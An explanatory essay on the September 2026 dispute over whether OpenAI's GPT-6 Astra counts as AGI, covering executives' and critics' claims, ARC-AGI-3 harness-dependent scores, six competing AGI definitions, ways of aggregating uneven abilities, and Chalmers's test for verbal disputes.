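# Why observers looking at the same language models disagree about closeness to general intelligence

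## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. Several AI companies say they aim to build one. People who use the same AI systems and read the same test results disagree about how close those systems are to AGI. Some think it already exists, some think it is years away, and some doubt that today's methods will ever produce it.

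OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 led to an unusually clear example of the disagreement. Within a week, two of the best-known executives in the industry had linked the model to the arrival of AGI, the organisation behind its most quoted test result had declined to do so, and several academics had said it was not AGI.

### What Astra is, and where the word came from

Astra is a language model, a neural network that learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, points out that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. A language model becomes an agent when its developers let it act (run programs, click through websites, edit files) and choose each step based on the result of the last. OpenAI presented Astra largely as an agent that operates a computer as a person would, and Franzen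 (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, lists online forms, spreadsheets, calendars and engineering software among the things it can use.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems with each other or with people. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, dominated the September argument. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. A model needs software, called a harness, to show it the game, pass on its moves and determine how much of its earlier reasoning it keeps. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

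The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for machines that would rival the human brain and could take over industrial or military work that needs human intelligence. Few people noticed. In the early 2000s Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same term to the researcher Ben Goertzel as a book title, and it caught on. Goertzel and Legg wanted a label for the field's original ambition, a machine that could think about anything, at a time when most researchers worked on narrow problems. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Nobody attached a test to the label, and Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, writes that there is still no universally accepted definition.

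### Who said what

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Sources' *Trailer* dates the episode to 1 September. Altman was criticising the term and did not assess Astra there. In July, however, he had used the term himself, telling another podcast that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, was near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

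Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, went further at the press briefing for Astra. (Franzen places the briefing on the day of release, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* places it on the day before.) His strongest claim was a personal opinion, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*: "For me personally, I do think we're there." He made a weaker claim that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

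When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman did not say yes. The term once had contractual consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Brockman replied that it no longer did and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's official account did not use the term at launch.

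Brockman was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before the launch and published the day after it. He said that the first AGI might turn out to be Astra, its predecessor or its successor, but that most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere in that range. He also admitted that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

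ARC Prize published its own results on 3 September. It called Astra a step change in what the leading models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It added that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize withheld a verdict on whether Astra is AGI, but much of the coverage did not distinguish this from a negative verdict.

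Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the most direct claim. On Sunday 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI on Astra and said that it had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 on the way. He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town the birthplace of AGI. According to The Next Web, Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

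Huang did not define AGI in his September post. In March, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, defining it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post did not include this definition. TechSpot reports that Huang had called AGI a senseless milestone on an earnings call shortly before Astra's release.

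Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University who is among the best-known critics of the present approach to AI, answered within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he wrote that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. These objections were about Huang's right to make the announcement, so they would stand even if Astra passed Marcus's own test, a list of ten tasks that he drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage.

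Academics joined the dispute over the next few days. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He expected such failures to be found but named none. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also did not believe that Astra was AGI, but her reason was that she saw no definition or measurement stable enough to judge it by. On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association, assessed Astra against the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

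### They mostly agreed about the model

People who disagreed sharply about how close Astra was to AGI mostly agreed about what it could do. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling it the best model his organisation had ever tested. On the same day and from the same data, ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding". Johnson granted that Astra might have remarkable new capabilities.

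Astra produced several impressive results. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. With Astra's help, it fell to 186. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. On a set of everyday computer tasks, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of about 75.

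A few facts were in dispute. The Next Web reports that *Fortune*'s Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. The figure for Astra's rate of invented answers on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed the record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize gives a different explanation, that in the run with the higher score the harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The gains were also uneven. On a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored level with its predecessor and about five points behind a model from Anthropic, a result that OpenAI included in its launch post.

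These points affect how big a jump Astra was, but they do little to explain the verdicts. Johnson held that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a new category of intelligence. A few percentage points would not change the mind of anyone who held that view, and Huang cited no score.

### Three questions in one argument

Observers disagreed partly because "is this AGI?" covers three questions: whether AGI is here, how far off it is if not, and whether systems of this kind can get there at all. People often answered one question, and others credited or blamed them for answering another.

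Huang and Brockman said that AGI had arrived, and the consultancy Forrester agreed in the title of its piece, with the proviso that this AGI is barely competent. People who think AGI is here disagree about when it arrived, and some date it to before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning language models. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had made that argument in 2023, and another group of academics made a similar case in *Nature* in February 2026. Marcus, Walsh and Halperin would have given the same answer about the previous model as they gave about Astra. Many verdicts on both sides therefore predated Astra.

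Asking how far off AGI is calls for an estimate rather than a yes or no. Altman's "very close" in July was a rough one. ARC Prize says its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Halperin looks at interest rates instead. He reasons that if investors expected AI to speed up economic growth dramatically, real interest rates would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Rates have climbed since 2021, and he attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres, but Astra's release hardly moved them. He expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom at double the speed. His evidence concerns what markets expect, and markets can be wrong, but he and ARC Prize are estimating the distance to AGI from entirely different data.

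Observers disagree about whether the method behind these models can produce general intelligence. In April 2026 Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI". A year earlier, Marcus (2025) had taken the other side in *Fortune*. His article *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* argued that pure scaling, or making models better by making them bigger, had failed to produce AGI after an investment of about half a trillion dollars. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not have to take in the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn better.

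OpenAI credits Astra to very large-scale training on text combined with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, so its success does not show what scaling alone can do. Observers also disagree about memory. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its training ends, whereas today's agents rely on written notes. Brockman called the difference a detail, saying that what counts is whether the whole system adapts to the user, wherever the memory is kept. Someone who thinks the learning has to happen inside the model can watch the same agent do the same work and remain unconvinced that it is close to general intelligence.

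If AGI has arrived with Astra, the other two questions are settled. Otherwise both stay open, and a person can think that Astra falls short, that its successor may not, and that the whole approach is sound. Mixing up the questions also makes people seem to disagree when they don't. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns, and The Next Web presented the two men as reading the same model in opposite ways. But Pachocki argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and a person can accept that and still agree with everything Huang wrote.

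Even after these questions are separated, observers can still reach different verdicts. They may use different definitions, such as Huang's billion-dollar company or ARC Prize's efficient learner. They may disagree about what performance, under what conditions, would show that a system meets a definition, and about whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the score that reflects the ability in question. Anyone who wants a date must also make assumptions about whether past progress will continue and what obstacles remain. All of these judgments can be affected by how probable people thought AGI was before they saw any of the evidence, and by how far they trust the companies that supply it.

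## Definitions of general intelligence and the verdicts they give

Testing a machine for "intelligence as broad as a human's" first requires deciding which humans to compare it with, which tasks to set, and how many it has to pass. An operational definition settles these questions in advance by stating which observations would count. Researchers and companies have offered many definitions of AGI, some far more precise than others, and six matter most in the argument over Astra.

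### The six definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous" systems that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". It does not specify which humans, whether to count work by hours or by wages, or whether manual jobs count. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean physical work. They like the charter's focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, but object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also point out that a system produces economic value only once people deploy it, and legal or social obstacles can delay the deployment of a capable system.

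ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, introduced the idea in 2019, when he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. On this view, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games has shown skill but little intelligence. For ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions, ARC Prize measured efficiency by counting actions. It tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People who gave up on a level don't affect its baseline, so the baseline is probably harder to match than a typical adult's performance.

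*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. To make that testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. It divides intelligence into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

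| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new kinds of problem | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
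| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The team chose equal weights to reward breadth. It left out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and it warns that the score does not directly predict automation. A machine could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do many jobs, or score only 60% and do a great many jobs well.

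Morris and colleagues proposed a scale called Levels of AGI, rather than a single threshold, which rates systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles are measured among people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. A general system gets the rating it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues left open what share of tasks is required, but expected it to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities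 and still count as generally intelligent.

In December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, turned their disagreement about AI progress into a bet with ten tasks. Four are things they thought one might expect of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts
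- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two tasks require expert ability: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. The last four are at the limits of what the best humans do: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

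Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. A panel of judges decides whether AI has succeeded. The systems may be adapted to a task, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but a separate system for each task would not count. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it fails.

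Jensen Huang's definition has a single condition, the billion-dollar company.

### Where they differ

| Definition | Compared with | Breadth | Reliability | Autonomy | Cost limit | Learning new things | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Humans, unspecified | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | High | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| ARC Prize | Humans; in its tests, the median successful player | Any skill a human can acquire | Not stated | Not stated | Human efficiency, counted in actions | The whole point | Not excluded, not tested |
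| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | Partly, through a test for invented answers | Not measured | None | One domain of ten | Excluded |
| Morris and colleagues | Percentiles of skilled adults | Most cognitive tasks | Part of performance | Separate scale | None | Required | Not required |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ordinary adults up to the best humans | Eight of ten tasks | Strict in several tasks | Little or no human help in three tasks | About $1 million and ten person-weeks per task | One task of ten | Excluded |
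| Huang | Not stated | One achievement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The verdict depends heavily on which humans a definition uses for comparison. Most well-educated adults would fail the Marcus-Brundage test, because passing eight of its ten tasks requires completing at least one of the book, the Oscar-calibre screenplay and the discovery. Roytburg nevertheless presents the list as a way of making the "well-educated adult" standard tangible. Marcus also co-authored the Hendrycks definition, which uses that standard, and Forrester complains that he moved from one standard to the other in his reply to Huang. Forrester also complains that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This second complaint seems right to the extent that AGI means matching an ordinary person. It has less force against Marcus and Brundage's own claim,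 because they said that success would be strong evidence of generality and did not say that failure would rule it out.

Definitions also differ on whether AI must be able to do tasks out of the box or be able to learn them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions by this distinction and by whether the tasks that count are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. A machine that already knows how to do nearly every office job but never learns anything new might satisfy OpenAI's charter. ARC Prize would be far more interested in a machine that starts out ignorant and learns any job in a week.

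OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be highly autonomous. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately, on a six-step scale from a human doing everything to a fully autonomous agent, because people may choose to use a very capable system as a tool. They would call such a system AGI if its abilities were good enough, even when its users supervised it closely.

Reliability gets the least attention, but it greatly affects how capable Astra appears. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. A definition that doesn't specify a success rate therefore leaves unclear whether Astra can take over a day's work or little more than an hour's.

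### What Astra meets, and what nobody has tested

The AGI Society made the most systematic attempt to apply these ideas to Astra, though it found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The older tests in its comparison include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which machines must do the jobs that people are paid to do. Some of these tests have no direct result for Astra. For the Imitation Game, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

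The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Around the time of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

Astra comes closest to meeting ARC Prize's definition. It took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The AGI Society cites the 96% without saying that it came from the setup that preserved Astra's hidden reasoning, not from the run that scored 62.7%. Astra was not similarly efficient in cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $19,000.

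ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, but its games cover only some of them. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency "rather than all of human intelligence", and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI. Huxiu adds that Astra throws away the notation it invents for a game when the game ends, so it doesn't build on that notation in later tasks. A person who learns a skill usually keeps it. Astra therefore passes on one family of games, and whether it meets the rest of the definition is unknown.

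To count as a general intelligence under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, Astra would need full marks in all ten domains, and somebody would have to run the tests to score it. In August 2026, the month before Astra's release, their website listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The domain to watch is long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. Agents such as Astra can write notes to themselves, but Hendrycks and colleagues set out to test underlying abilities, because a system might solve a general task by compensating for an ability it lacks. It is therefore unclear how many points good notes would earn.

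The economist Basil Halperin was confident that AI has not met this standard. As an example, he told Roytburg that an AI managed to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify only while he sat "babysitting it for three hours". The AI was GPT-5.6, though, and Astra is considerably faster at computer tasks.

Whether Astra is AGI on Morris and colleagues' scale depends on which level counts. They rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" in September 2023, so Astra is at least that, and someone who takes the label at face value can say that AGI arrived three years before Astra. "Competent AGI", which the team thought the best match for most earlier definitions, requires Astra to be at least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Astra plausibly meets that standard, but the published scores can't establish it. Its 72.6% on everyday computer tasks, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench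 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench are shares of tasks passed, not percentiles among skilled people. A score of 72.6% would be far above the median if the median professional got 35%, and far below it if she got 95%. Morris and colleagues didn't build a benchmark, because they thought a much wider group of people should choose the tasks.

OpenAI's charter has the same problem on a bigger scale. None of the results in the AGI Society's list compares Astra with workers across the economy, and the 70-minute figure suggests that "highly autonomous" is an overstatement wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Job statistics don't settle it either, because they reflect how companies use AI rather than what Astra can do. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI intensively were more likely to be adding staff, and a finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds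 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. On the public evidence, then, Astra doesn't meet OpenAI's own definition. A defender of Brockman could still argue that Astra has the ability and the economy hasn't caught up.

Marcus and Brundage's judges have until the end of 2027 and beyond to rule. The evidence so far is patchy:

- **New video games.** ARC-AGI-3 is directly relevant. But the bet covers almost any new video game, and ARC's are small and turn-based.
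- **Proofs.** Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is impressive. After a mathematician raised concerns about this task, the two men settled on a test of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, limited to proofs that build on existing formal libraries, with success on all 20 required.
- **Discoveries.** Astra helped to narrow the known gap between prime numbers, but the bet requires a Nobel-calibre result with little or no human involvement.
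- **Books and screenplays.** The AGI Society's list of scores has nothing that bears on these.

Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent by itself, does it. The nearest thing to a trial in Huxiu's account is a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran autonomously. It fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened well before Astra came out, so it is weak evidence about Astra. Even a success would show little about breadth, since nearly all humans would fail Huang's test and a machine could pass it by being brilliant at business but hopeless at nearly everything else.

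The dispute over whether AGI has arrived doesn't prove that it hasn't, because people may be using different thresholds. If they use six, a system can cross two of them without settling the dispute. Huxiu argues that the dispute is proof, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would end it.

### How to combine uneven abilities

AI systems are far above human level at some things and far below it at others, so even people who agree on which abilities to test have to decide how to combine the results.

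A hypothetical system has five abilities, at 98%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 10% of adult level. Whether it counts as generally intelligent depends on the rule a definition applies to those levels.

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 70 | 70.6 | Pass |
| Most abilities at 90 or above | 3 of 5 | Pass |
| Four in five abilities at 90 or above | 3 of 5 | Fail |
| Geometric mean of at least 70 | 55.0 | Fail |
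| Harmonic mean of at least 70 | 33.7 | Fail |
| Weakest ability at least 70 | 10 | Fail |

The geometric mean multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, and the harmonic mean averages their reciprocals and inverts the result. Both pull the total down towards the weak scores.

The rule also determines what counts as progress. If the developers raise the weakest ability from 10 to 30, the average rises by only four points, to 74.6, while the harmonic mean rises from 33.7 to 61.1. The number of abilities at 90 or above doesn't change. If they instead raise the 60 to 90, the system passes the four-in-five rule, though its weakest ability still scores 10.

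Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this reasoning to the Hendrycks scores. An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and Fourati thinks this is wrong for general intelligence, because human abilities depend on one another: reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

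The s values are the domain scores and n is the number of domains. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lowering p moves the result closer to the weakest score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (a point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give), 16% on the geometric mean, 0% on the harmonic mean and 24% on Fourati's combined measure. GPT-4 gets 27% on the ordinary average and 7% on the combined measure.

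This reasoning has some merit, since a worker who forgets everything overnight is not 90% of a good worker. But the exact numbers are sensitive to how zeros are handled. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million. With a floor of one in a hundred, the geometric mean of the same published Hendrycks scores would be about 39% instead of about 15%. Fourati also argues that 24% is the more valid figure because it is close to GPT-5's scores of about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the ARC series. This is weak support, since two percentages on different scales have no particular reason to match.

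Fourati agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about what would count as AGI, but disagrees with them about how far GPT-5 was from it. Their definitions agree at 100% because no domain can score above its maximum. A system therefore gets 100% on the ordinary average only if it gets full marks in every domain, and then every other average is 100% too.

### Whether "human level" means anything

All of this assumes that human ability is a fixed point to measure from, which Majumdar (2026) disputes in *The Relativity of AGI*. People differ by education, culture and the tools they have, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way of adding up abilities and no fixed budget of time or resources. Humans also aren't general in any formal sense, since they fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI is meaningful only if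 it specifies a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring and a limit on resources, and that strong claims without these are "not false but undefined".

These details can change the result greatly. One of his measures is the highest score that a system reaches on all but a chosen share of tasks. If the five invented abilities each account for a fifth of the tasks, the system scores 90 when it may fail 40% of tasks, 60 when it may fail 20%, and 10 when it may fail only 10%.

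Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and say that human intelligence is not general. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, who is bad at chess compared with a program that is not hard to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time, memory or data, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

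Both sides could be right about this without making the comparison with humans useless. People are the only example of general intelligence available, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, and a rough target can still guide a field. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this defence because they think a misleading goal leads researchers to try to copy humans, when AI could be useful in ways that humans aren't. That is a reason to want a different goal, but it doesn't show that the comparison is uninformative. Morris and colleagues' percentiles, for instance, don't assume that humans can do everything. They require a list of tasks and a sample of people who can do them, which is most of what Majumdar says is missing.

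The vagueness also matters more for some systems than for others. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, so it made little difference whether it was compared with a typical adult or an expert. Astra beats the median successful player at unfamiliar games but fails more than a quarter of a set of everyday computer tasks, so the verdict can depend on which people and tasks are chosen.

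## Disputes about the word and disputes about the system

When two people disagree about whether Astra is AGI, they may disagree about what it can do, or they may agree about that but mean different things by "AGI". Philosophers call a disagreement verbal if it comes entirely from how people use a word. A verbal disagreement can look like a factual one, because in both cases one person says that Astra is AGI and the other says that it isn't.

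### Chalmers's test

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), David Chalmers illustrates a dispute about a word with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Once people say which meaning they have in mind, they have nothing left to argue about.

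Asking for definitions often fails, because people can't always define the words they use. Chalmers's test gets by without them:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms. For AGI, that means banning "human-level intelligence" and "truly intelligent" as well.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two people still disagree about. It has to be part of the original dispute, so that if they settled it, they would settle the original dispute too.
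3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about the facts. If there isn't, it is verbal.

Two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may find that they agree about everything else once they stop using the word "planet".

The sentence "Astra is AGI" can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of observers and a factual dispute between another. If the observers also disagree about what the replacement words mean, they have to repeat the test without those words. Chalmers allows an exception for a few words so basic that people cannot state a real disagreement without them. "AGI" is not one of these, since everyone in this argument can describe abilities, tasks and costs without it.

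### Agüera y Arcas and Bach

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived with the first language models, while Joscha Bach thinks that today's models still fall short. Musser explains the first view by separating how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Agüera y Arcas thinks that a model learns so much about the world by predicting text that the range of tasks you could give it "becomes open-ended". Bach objects that the models are wasteful, because they have to read so much and use vast computing power to answer even the simplest question.

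With the banned words gone, three sentences cover most of what they said:

- The first language models could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do.
- They learned from far more text than any person reads.
- People learn more from less.

Neither man told Musser anything that conflicts with any of these. Chalmers suggests replacing the disputed word with a separate term for each meaning, so "open-ended AI" can stand for what Agüera y Arcas describes and "economical AI" for what Bach wants. On these points they disagree only about the word, since Agüera y Arcas can accept that nobody has built economical AI and Bach can accept that open-ended AI has existed for years.

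Agüera y Arcas and Bach may still have a factual disagreement about future models. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to develop ever broader abilities. Musser points out that people don't work this way, since some lose their language to brain damage and can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly. If Bach thinks that systems that learn so inefficiently will eventually stop improving, he and Agüera y Arcas expect different things from the next generation of models. But Bach's remarks to Musser seem to set a standard more than they make a prediction.

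The test has to be applied twice to Ben Goertzel's view of Astra. He told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. "Creative spark" is hardly clearer than "general intelligence", so it too has to be replaced, with an example of work that a person with the spark would finish and Astra wouldn't. Until somebody gives such an example, it is hard to tell whether Goertzel and an admirer of Astra disagree about anything it does.

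Chalmers notes that people can also agree only in words. Jensen Huang and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI is here, but Huang's only stated definition is the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Agüera y Arcas counts even the first language models as AGI, and they could not have created one.

### Hassabis, LeCun and Amodei at Davos

Other disputes are about the systems themselves. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports one from the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be doing all the work that software developers do now within a year, and would reach "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta two months earlier to found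 a company, said that large language models would never reach it.

The ban doesn't affect Amodei's forecasts, since neither contains a banned word. The deadline for the first is January 2027, and the second is a year later.

Hassabis and Amodei disagree partly about what "AGI" means. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. A model could take over every software job without coming near that standard, so Hassabis could accept Amodei's first forecast without changing his own view of how close AGI is.

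Hassabis said that AI had begun to tackle unproved conjectures but that coming up with its own breakthrough conjectures was "much harder". He said AI still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, and improve its long-term memory, reasoning and planning. He thought this might take one or two more breakthroughs, and he put AGI five to ten years away. If Nobel-level research requires new ideas, he and Amodei disagree about what machines will be doing in January 2028.

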